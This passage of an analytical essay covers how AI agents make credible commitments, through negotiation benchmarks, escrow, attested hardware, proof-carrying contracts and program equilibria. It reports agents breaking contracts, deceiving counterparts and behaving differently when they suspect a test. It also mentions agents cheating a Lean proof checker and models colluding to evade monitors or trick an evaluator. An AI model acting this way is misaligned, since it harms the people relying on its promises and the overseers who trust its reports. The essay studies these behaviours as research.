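| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | $1.25 |
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | $2.68 |
| Supplier, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | $1.40 |
| Supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | $2.46 |
| Supplier, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | $5.21 |

The house seller stands to lose about $0.67 for each dollar of possible gain. At those stakes, relying on the agent would be justified in every row except the first. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most reliable supplier but broke nearly half its contracts as a customer, so a reputation earned in one role may not carry over to another. Breaches stayed about as common when the terms became much easier to satisfy, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain them.

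GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the worst figure, broke the contract in nine games out of ten as a customer, but it complied in 83% of the weeks before the supplier had broken any term. It typically paid until the last delivery had arrived and then withheld the final payment. The resolute-choice argument fails to rule out this kind of limited cheating, because a supplier who expected it might still prefer the contract to no deal. The supplier could also demand the money earlier. For this agent, *q* was about 0.1 for the whole contract but far higher for most of the individual payments.

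ContractSim does not show whether a model would carry out a threat when doing so would leave its principal worse off. Models stopped cooperating in 89.5% to 100% of games in which the other side broke the contract first, but their partner in the main test of this was an exploiter that would never pay or deliver anything, so stopping was also the most profitable response. Claude Opus 5, for example, lost an average of $19.60 as a supplier by reacting too slowly.

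Sajja and Zimmermann sharply reduced unprovoked breaches with short additions to the prompt. They told some agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. They told others that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts if they breached this one. With such prompts, unprovoked breaches occurred in between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. At those rates, a partner could reasonably risk between $6.60 and $35 for each dollar it stood to gain.

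This reliability lowered the principals' earnings. Without the extra prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol earned its customers $366 on average, compared with $344 for the conditional complier. With both prompts, customers' earnings fell towards the conditional complier's level and suppliers' earnings fell well below it. A principal who will never meet the other party again would earn more by leaving the prompts out, and the other party cannot see whether they are there.

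### From a measured rate to a real deal

The hidden prompt is the most serious problem for the dispositional view. Fixed weights give a fixed response to each input, but the principal writes much of the input. When the seller rehearses with the model, she measures *q* under her guess at the buyer's instructions. In ContractSim, a sentence or two in the prompt determined whether an agent was usually safe to rely on or often unsafe.

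All three studies told the models to maximize their own payoff. Breaking a non-binding announcement in such a game is arguably like bluffing at poker, and shows only that the models followed instructions. That is a fair defense of their honesty, but it is less reassuring to the seller, because a principal who wants a good price is likely to give similar instructions. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the rates in *When Agents Lie* as estimates for deployed systems.

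The set-up of an experiment may also encourage deception, for example by asking an agent to plan its announcement separately from its action. To test this, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts mentioned neither deception nor strategy (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*). The agents still deceived in 28.65% of messages when their goals were fully aligned, and in 21.65% when they were competing. So the prompts alone cannot explain the deception in the earlier games. The higher rate among agents with aligned goals is odd, though, and a rate of deceptive messages does not translate directly into a rate of broken promises.

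Behaviour in a rehearsal may differ from behaviour in the deal. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a seller's hundredth identical negotiation would look like one. Even a model that did not identify the test might act differently when more was at stake. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, 2026) found that deception increased with the pressure of events across 11 frontier models. It also found that long interactions produced forms of deception, such as "chains of deception", that single-turn tests cannot detect. Short, low-stakes rehearsals would then overestimate *q* in the deals where the seller has most to lose.

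A measured rate also goes out of date. Across the three studies, the experimenters tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rate measured on one may not hold for the next. A developer can replace a model after it makes a promise but before the promise falls due. Agents can also change by revising themselves in response to results. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that deception emerged spontaneously when agents evolved in a competitive bidding game. If breaking promises wins contracts, an agent that learns from its successes may become less reliable than the version its partners tested.

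### Training for honesty

If prompts can raise *q* but the principal controls them, the natural alternative is training. A developer could train a model to keep its promises even when its principal would prefer that it break them, and this restriction would apply to every customer. The developer also has more to lose from cheating than a principal does in a single deal, since evidence that its models cheat would reduce the value of every promise they make.

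Anthropic is attempting something close to this. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude sets a standard of honesty that is close to an absolute rule, and places ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. Claude is supposed to be honest with the other side in a negotiation, even though it does not represent that side's interests, and to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A model that fully met these standards would remove much of the seller's uncertainty about hidden prompts and rehearsals.

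The results so far are mixed. Claude Opus 5, which came out after the constitution, had the lowest breach rate of the three customers in ContractSim but the highest of the three suppliers. In one game, it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. None of the three studies compared a model before and after honesty training, so they cannot show what effect the training had.

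Honesty is also separate from promise-keeping. An honest agent does not make a promise that it intends to break, but it may sincerely promise to deliver and later change its mind because delivering costs too much. The ContractSim agents had not even made the promises themselves, since the experimenters gave them finished contracts. To raise *q*, a developer would have to train models to treat an existing promise as a reason to act even when keeping it has become burdensome. The developer would also have to train them to notice the promise, which the models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* often seemed not to do.

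Honesty alone would still make some announcements more informative. If an honest agent says that $16,000 is its final offer, the seller learns that the principal has not yet authorized it to pay more. But the principal can raise the limit tomorrow, and the agent will not have lied. A buyer who wants to bluff can also choose a less honest model, or retrain one whose weights are public, so the seller can benefit from a model's honesty only if she knows which model she is dealing with.

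## The view that the surrounding system makes the commitment

On this view, the model only selects a commitment, and something outside the model enforces it. Suppose a buyer's agent promises to complete a purchase on Friday and deposits $4,000 with a third party, who will pay it to the seller if the purchase doesn't go through. The seller would lose only $4,000 from a broken promise, so the deposit protects her whatever the model's instructions are and however often the principal runs it. She therefore has less need to know which model she is dealing with. The model's statelessness then doesn't weaken the commitment, just as a signed contract still binds someone who forgets signing it.

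The argument is strong as far as it goes, but each device binds only what it controls, and somebody can usually still undo it.

### Irreversible tool calls

The simplest device is an action that nobody can undo. If the buyer's agent moves all but $16,000 of the buyer's money into an account that stays locked for a year, the agent can't pay $17,000 during that year, whatever its later inputs contain. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which the operator can always roll back by cutting text, and the changes it has made to the world, which may be permanent. It classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would cost too much.

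The seller still has to find out whether a particular call is irreversible, and she can't learn that from the agent's permission to use a tool. Deleting a file, for example, doesn't commit the agent if a backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the tool's own annotations implied a different class. Their labels are drafts, so some of the mismatches may be their own errors. In their experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on details such as whether anyone had saved the earlier state and what had changed since.

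At present, agent software can seldom undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and even fewer had ways to reverse outside effects such as payments. But a principal can also turn to a bank, since banks already void fraudulent transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar rollbacks for agents that malfunction or are hijacked. Such safeguards would make agents safer to use, but would also weaken any commitment that depends on an action being final.

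### Published hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. An agent can use this to fix a choice without revealing it. It adds a long random string to its price limit and sends the seller the hash of the two together. When it later reveals the text, she can check that the hash matches. Without the random string, she could hash every price from $1 to $20,000 and see which one matched.

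A hash would let a Hangman host prove that it had not switched words, provided the scaffolding stored the word. But a hash does not restrict what the agent does next, so an agent that has published the hash of "$16,000" can still pay $17,000. The agent can also refuse to reveal the text, or publish hashes of several limits and reveal whichever suits it. The method therefore works best under rules that allow each party one hash and penalize failure to reveal the text, as in a sealed-bid auction. *Conditional Recall* cites research on auctions that use cryptographic commitments.

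### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow, in which a third party holds money until a condition is met, changes the seller's arithmetic directly. Without a deposit, she should rely on a promise when the agent's reliability *q* exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). If she receives a deposit *d* after a breach, her loss falls to *l* − *d*, and the condition becomes

*q* > (*l* − *d*) / (*g* + *l* − *d*).

If she stands to gain $6,000 or lose $4,000, a deposit of $2,000 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25, and a deposit of $4,000 lowers it to zero. If she stood to lose $54,000 instead, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 would take a deposit of $50,000. The deposit should also raise *q*, because breaking the promise now costs the principal money.

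When escrow backs a threat, the forfeited money has to go to someone other than the target. If the buyer would owe the seller $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, the seller could offer to give it back, and the threat would no longer be credible.

With escrow, the agent can still break its promise and lose the deposit, and it will if the principal gains more than the deposit from the breach. The holder of the money must also judge whether the agent kept its promise. It is easy to check whether a sale closed on Friday, but harder to judge whether a caterer's food was good enough.

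A smart contract replaces the holder with a program, and Chan and colleagues point out that the other agent can verify its terms on the blockchain. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), even the people who wrote such a contract cannot recall it, because thousands of independent computers hold copies of the chain. However, many developers have the contract's public address pass requests to a second program, which anyone with an administrator's key can replace. A seller who doesn't check for such a key may be relying on terms that the buyer can rewrite.

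A smart contract controls only the assets it holds, so it cannot enforce a promise to pay from an account that the principal can empty. The contract also depends on others for facts about the outside world. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's condition, which needs a reliable digital source for that information. Whoever supplies the data can trigger or block the payment by misreporting. The parties can sometimes misreport together. If a contract would destroy $5,000 of the buyer's money whenever the recorded sale price exceeded $16,000, the buyer and seller could record exactly $16,000 and settle the rest in cash.

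### Programs sealed in attested hardware

Unlike escrow, which only protects the seller, attested hardware can let her find out what the agent is. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes its defining capability as remote attestation, in which the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of the code it is running and a distant party checks that evidence.

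Attestation could remove several reasons to doubt that a measured rate of promise-keeping applies to the current offer. The seller could confirm that the model making the offer is the one she rehearsed with, that its instructions are the ones she saw, and that the scaffolding sends the model's first reply instead of choosing among a hundred. If the sealed program also contained a line of ordinary code that blocked any payment above $16,000, she would not need to rely on the model's disposition. Two agents could also use attestation to show each other their programs and make their commitments depend on what they found.

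Whoever owns the machine running the agent could undermine its commitment. *VET Your Agent* (2025) calls an agent's autonomy nominal if the host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its outputs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that generate their own signing keys inside sealed hardware, so even the person who deployed them cannot extract the keys or sign in their place. If only those keys can release the money for the house, the buyer cannot spend it without the agent.

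The principal of an agent that runs on protected hardware may still be able to override its commitment, because he typically keeps a separate set of owner keys and sets the agent's objective. A program that accepts new instructions from its owner is no more committed than an ordinary chatbot, however well the hardware protects it. Attestation only identifies the program, so somebody has to read the code to find out whether it accepts such instructions.

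The host can also switch the machine off. A halted agent can't carry out a promise to act, though it will still keep a promise to refrain. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that would earn their own money and use it to rent new machines. They could survive one host's refusal to run them, but they would also be harder for anyone else to stop.

The hardware is also vulnerable. *Conditional Recall* lists attacks that exploit a processor's cache timing, speculative execution, and memory access patterns. Using the hardware slows computation modestly, by at most 7% on one generation of Nvidia's chips.

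### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines attested hardware and escrow with formal proof. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The hired agent works for the agency, and the family cannot inspect it.

The two sides first sign a contract written in a formal language. Its clauses must hold at every instant:

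- The trip's costs, including fees, come to at most 2,000 EUR.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a goal of confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The agency receives 300 EUR, separate from the travel budget, if its agent reaches the goal within 30 days.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the passport and the 300 EUR in escrow and runs the agency's agent in a sealed environment. The agent can act only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim settlement. Both sides use remote attestation to check that the agreed version of the Airlock is running, so they do not have to trust the owner of the machine.

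With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call. The contract includes a model of every tool, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which states whether the system could pass through state *s*′ while the tool runs on input *i* from state *s*. Let *v* be what the agent can see, and let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses. The agent has to prove that, for every active state *s* that satisfies *C*(*s*) and would look like *v*,

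- at least one *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and
- every such *s*′ satisfies *C*(*s*′).

The second condition keeps the contract safe even when the agent cannot see everything. The first is needed because a call with no modelled outcomes would satisfy the second automatically. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved and leaves only the proof to the agent. Agents have previously cheated a system for submitting proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, by redefining the notation so that the statement became trivial.

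Checking a proof is easy, though finding one may be hard. The Airlock keeps monitoring the contract while the agent works, and the proof must allow for changes during a stated number of monitoring steps. If the agent takes longer than that, its request expires.

In the example, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating from the contract's "expert", a language model whose prompt both sides fixed at signing. The expert gives the Belvedere 5, and a second request returns the same recorded answer. The Hotel Aurora gets 8, and the agent books it for one night at 900 EUR.

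The budget part of that proof is simple arithmetic. A booking that could cost up to *m* is acceptable if *m* plus the amount already committed is at most 2,000 EUR. This 900 EUR booking is acceptable and leaves 1,100 EUR for the other two nights. A fixed limit of 600 EUR a night would also protect the budget, but it would reject this booking even if the other nights cost 500 EUR each and the total came to 1,900 EUR.

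Later, the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's, so it does not need to recognize the email as an attack. It also rejects a claim for payment made before the visa arrives. Once the visa and all the bookings are in place, the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and the Airlock releases the 300 EUR without asking the family, who therefore cannot withhold payment for finished work. If the consulate had refused the visa or the 30 days had run out, the Airlock would have ended the contract and refunded the escrow.

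Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that the Airlock settles the contract only if the agent has reached the goal, terminates it only on the agreed grounds, and begins settling or terminating it by the deadline. These results rest on seven assumptions, none about the agent's intentions.

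| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof about the budget |
| The tool models cover every change a call can make to the records | A call records two bookings where the model allows for one |
| The Airlock starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | It waits too long and misses the deadline |
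| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the price after the check |
| The records stay true of the world | The payment provider charges more than the recorded limit |
| The clauses and goal express what the parties want | The three hotels are in three different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agency's agent also has the family's card number |

The budget guarantee depends partly on an outside party, the payment provider. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it records the most that the instruction could cost, *r*. The provider sets a limit, *u*, and charges an actual amount, *a*. The Airlock's code ensures that *u* ≤ *r*, and the contract keeps the sum of all *r* within 2,000 EUR, but only the provider can ensure that *a* ≤ *u*. If it does, the family stays within budget even when charges arrive after the contract has closed. The hotel ratings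 are less secure, since they come from a language model that a cleverly written description might sway.

The Airlock can stop an agent from breaking the rules but cannot make it do the work. An agent that never called a tool would satisfy every clause, and the family would get its 300 EUR back but no holiday. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time, or whether the arrangement saves more than it costs. The Airlock also controls only what it holds. It could reject every payment above $16,000 for a house, and the buyer could still pay $17,000 from another account.

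### Forgetting as a commitment

An agent can also bind itself by giving up information. *Conditional Recall* describes a pill that erases chosen memories and can be taken in front of others. For a person this is a thought experiment, but an AI agent could come close by running on attested hardware with a program that provably deletes what it has learned.

In one of the paper's games, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. In dollar terms, the customer values the product at some amount between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely and the same value on both days. A pharmacist who remembers whether the customer bought on the first day will use that to set the second day's price. In equilibrium, she charges $3 on the first day, then $6 on the second if he bought and $3 if he didn't.

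The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if he values the product at $6 or more. If he values it at exactly $6, buying on the first day gains him $3 that day and nothing on the second, and waiting also gains him $3. There is a 40% chance that he buys on both days, paying $3 and then $6, and a 30% chance that he waits and then pays $3. Her average revenue is 0.4 × ($3 + $6) + 0.3 × $3 = $4.50.

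If the customer can see that the pharmacist forgets him overnight, her forgetting has the same effect as a promise not to raise the price, so he has no reason to hold back from buying. She charges $5 on both days, and half the time he buys on both, so she earns $5.00 on average.

The customer loses slightly more than the pharmacist gains. His average benefit, what the product is worth to him minus what he pays, falls from $3.25 to $2.50. The pharmacist would also be tempted to cheat. If he believed that she had forgotten when she had not, she could raise her average revenue to about $5.63 by offering him the product for $2.50 on the second day whenever he had refused it on the first. He therefore needs proof that she has forgotten.

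Even if the model is stateless, the operator can keep the transcript, so the transcript has to be deleted inside hardware that no copy can leave.

The same device would help with the sale of secrets. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay once he knows it. An agent that provably forgot whatever it declined to buy could inspect first. Forgetting can also help in bargaining, as in the paper's example of a shopper haggling over a carpet. He takes a pill that makes him lose track of how long he has been haggling. He would then repeat the same low offer forever, so the seller gives in. This assumes only the shopper can take the pill. If the seller could take it too, he could presumably hold out for his own price.

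### Who can still undo each device

Undoing a commitment is different from stalling it, and different people often have the power to do each.

| Device | Who can undo it | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible tool call | A bank, court or service able to reverse the effect | Nobody, once it has run |
| Published hash | Nobody can change the choice | The agent or its principal, by not revealing the text |
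| Escrow | The holder, or both parties by agreement | The holder |
| Smart contract | The holder of an upgrade key, if one exists | Whoever supplies its outside data |
| Attested program | The principal, if the program obeys the owner's keys; anyone who extracts its own keys | The host, by switching it off |
| Proof-carrying contract | Anyone who breaks the hardware or controls a service it relies on | The host, or the agent by doing nothing |
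| Verified forgetting | Anyone who kept a copy elsewhere | The host, by halting the program before it deletes |

A well-designed commitment device takes the power to undo the commitment away from the principal and gives it to outsiders, such as a bank or a chip maker. This helps only if the outsiders are independent of the principal, since a principal that also runs the host or holds the upgrade key can undo the commitment itself.

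### The dispute over human override

These devices are credible because they remove the principal's control, which also makes them dangerous. Besides the incentive to shut humans out, Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if people could bind the weapons to complicated demands. Even a promise can help an extortionist, since ransomware works better when the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment.

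Enforcement also makes mistakes harder to correct. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user does not support. A stranger who can persuade an agent to abandon a promise can perhaps also persuade it to make one, and an enforcement device would then hold the principal to that promise.

One response is to keep a person in charge of every consequential action. Chan and colleagues describe oversight layers, which flag an agent's risky actions so that someone can reject them. But a buyer who can reject his agent's actions can also reject the payment it promised, so the seller must still trust the buyer. The person in charge may also judge badly. Hammond and colleagues recount a case from 2003 in which the operators of an automated American missile defence system had a minute to override it but chose to trust it, and it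 shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

The conflict is less severe if the person reviews the commitment before it takes effect. The family can study the travel contract for as long as it likes before signing, and can agree in advance on grounds for ending it, such as a refused visa. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for payments between agents, in which the parties agree to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. The seller can accept such an exception because the buyer does not decide when it applies.

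Promises and threats differ in who may cancel them, so another option is a device that always lets the affected person cancel. Such a device would support most promises and few threats. However, it would still support the hacker's promise to restore the data, which the victim would not want to cancel, and it would rule out the house buyer's final offer, which most people would consider fair bargaining.

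### Devices limited in scope

Commitments in ordinary bargaining require much less than an irrevocable machine. The buyer values the house at $20,000, so paying more than $16,000 gains him at most $4,000 compared with walking away. A penalty slightly above $4,000 makes his limit credible, and the most he can lose through a mistake is the penalty or the missed bargain. The travel contract has similar limits, since it covers one budget, one passport and 30 days.

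*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent delegated if its owner keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals, and autonomous if nobody has that authority, even if someone could still shut the agent down. A family that signs the travel contract gives up this authority over a small part of its affairs for a month, while a principal that gives an agent keys, money and machines of its own may give it up for good.

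Limits on each device are not enough, because an extortionist can make thousands of small threats. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that operators of Airlocks could require approval or disclosure for certain contracts. Hammond and colleagues favour rules on where agents may make commitments, and research into agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly. Such rules would be easier to apply to companies that sell enforcement as a service than to someone who writes a smart contract on a public blockchain, where no operator reviews the terms.

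### The principal's legal liability

The law can also make a breach costly. An AI agent is not generally a legal person, but the people and companies behind it may be liable for what it does. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legally answerable person or company, much as number plates link cars to their owners. The link could be visible only to authorized parties. It would give the other side someone to sue, and evidence that the agent had entered a contract on that person's or company's behalf.

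To the seller, a legal claim is like a deposit that she might not receive. If she expects to recover her $4,000 half the time, her average loss from a breach is $2,000 and she can rely on the agent when *q* exceeds 0.25, just as with $2,000 in escrow. A lawsuit is slower and costs money, but it ties up no funds in advance and can cover breaches nobody thought to program for. Liability can also fill gaps in a technical guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, such as the payment provider's promise to respect its limits.

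Liability favours promises over threats more clearly than any of the technical devices do. A principal who breaks a contract may owe damages, while one who drops a threat owes nothing, and one who carries it out may be sued or prosecuted. Liability also gives principals a reason to check what their agents sign.

The weakness of this view is that somebody has to be there to pay. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that an owner may still be held responsible for an agent it has no authority over, but a court must first find that owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers agents on public blockchains that outlive their principals. Such an agent can continue for as long as anyone runs the chain, and if it runs out of money, anybody can revive it by sending it a little. Its commitments could remain in force with nobody left to sue and nobody with the authority to release it from them.

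## Commitments conditional on the other agent's program

If attested hardware let two agents inspect each other's programs, each could make its behaviour depend on what the other's program would do. This would make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where unconditional commitments fail. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

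| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 earns more by defecting, whether player 1 binds itself to cooperate or to defect. But when player 1 binds itself to cooperate if and only if player 2 does, player 2 earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

The outcome is harder to determine when both players make conditional commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite,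 no pair of moves keeps both promises.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. If two retailers each print a price of $500 in their advertisements and promise to charge $50 less than the other's printed price, both sell at $450.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program can serve as such a commitment because it is both instructions and a text that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player would gain by replacing only their own. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea back to a 1988 paper by Howard.

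Tennenholtz's example, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. This holds even if they play only once.

Tennenholtz extends the construction to other games. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the programs match. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. A program equilibrium can therefore produce any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this minimum.

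The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues goes further for two-player games by including outcomes that require a shared coin toss. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. If the players decide independently and each fights with the same probability, each can expect at most 3.125, when that probability is 62.5%. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each expects 5.

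The players can produce a fair toss without trusting each other. Each submits a commitment containing a 0 or a 1 picked at random. Player 1 fights if the two numbers match, and player 2 fights if they differ. Neither can improve its chances as long as the other's number is random. Under the theorem, either player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

Many of the bargains that these commitments can support are lopsided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, player 1's program could cooperate 40% of the time if player 2 submits a particular program that always cooperates with it, and defect otherwise. If player 2 learns of this before submitting its own program, it can earn 0.2 by complying or at most 0 by refusing, so it complies and player 1 earns 2.6. If both players submit ultimatums like this at once, neither submits the program the other demanded, so both defect. Conditional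 commitments therefore remove the temptation to defect, but each player still has a reason to commit first.

### Recognizing a program written differently

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the only difference is a renamed variable. If two companies wrote the same rule independently, their programs would therefore defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts.

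A program could also try to prove how its opponent will behave. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because DupocBot then cooperates only when the other program will too.

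Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. Both searches succeed despite this circularity because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *C* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. Ignoring the limit on proof length, the argument runs as follows.

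1. The code of DupocBot shows that if *C* has a proof, *C* is true, because the search will find the proof and the program will cooperate.
2. Logicians know how to construct statements that refer to themselves. Let *L* be the statement "if *L* has a proof, then *C* is true".
3. Suppose *L* has a proof. The proof system can then prove what *L* states, and can also verify that *L* has a proof. Together these give a proof of *C*, so by step 1, *C* is true.
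4. Step 3 has shown that if *L* has a proof, *C* is true. That is exactly what *L* states, so *L* now has a proof.
5. By step 3, *C* therefore has a proof too. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument does not rely on a premise that either program cooperates. When proofs are limited to *k* symbols, the proof fits if *k* is large enough. The pair is a program equilibrium because if a player switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, DupocBot will also defect.

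Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and many others in a Lean formalization of about 159,000 lines, most of which language-model agents wrote. They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. A conditional cooperator that cooperates by default can therefore lose to one that defects by default.

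Searching through every proof of up to *k* symbols is impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler program in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, always with a run that cooperates, and every earlier run copies that choice. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε. If ε is 5%, the defector earns 0.15 on average, less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating.

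### When programs know less about each other

Real agents rarely see each other's complete programs, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a list of programs that its opponent might be running, with a probability for each. The adapted DupocBot cooperates if the programs it can prove would cooperate with it have a total probability of at least α, a threshold called its caution. This version can be exploited. If α is 0.8 and the list gives 85% to cooperators, it will cooperate even when its opponent is one of the defectors in the other 15%.

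Information about the other program helps only if it reveals how that program will behave. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but behaves however the player replacing it wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, provided the players don't randomize over programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

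This result bears on the house seller's rehearsals with the buyer's model, which can deter the model from acting differently in the deal only if it cannot tell a rehearsal from the deal. Duclaux and colleagues likewise connect the result to models that recognize when someone is evaluating them.

To measure the effect of transparency, they used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They scored transparency from 0, where a program has no information about which of the eight it faces, to 1, where it has full information. They lowered transparency in two ways, one that made programs with similar behavior harder to tell apart and one that did the same for programs with similar code.

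At each level of caution (α), full cooperation became possible only above a transparency threshold. With α at 0.8 and similar behaviour blurring the programs' identities, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when similar behaviour blurred the identities and 0.07 when similar code did. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate fully.

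Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Above the threshold, every population settled on full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, nearly all settled on defection, but in a few narrow ranges they cycled.

The jump is so sharp partly because each program switches from defection to cooperation when a probability crosses a fixed threshold, so gradual changes in information can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. The main analysis also relies on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

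### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues did this work because they were worried about cooperation between AI systems. Some safety methods rely on one model challenging another's arguments or reporting its misconduct. Suppose two models could both pursue aims their overseers would reject if neither reported the other, but each would gain by reporting. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Programs that could verify each other's silence would defeat the oversight.

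The concern has some support from outside the theory. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident shows that agents will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, but not that transparency caused them to, since they were not running anything like DupocBot.

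Transparency that would help a buyer and seller reach an honest deal could therefore also help two models evade their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling what agents can learn about one another. For instance, an overseer might hide the identity of a monitored model from the model monitoring it. This would also make it harder for the two models to make legitimate commitments to each other.

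### Language models as readers of programs

A language model can read a program and predict what it will do without searching for a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models were following the logic and not just recognizing names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

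| Model | Original code | Code with all names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, prompted to reason step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to reason step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 41.5% |

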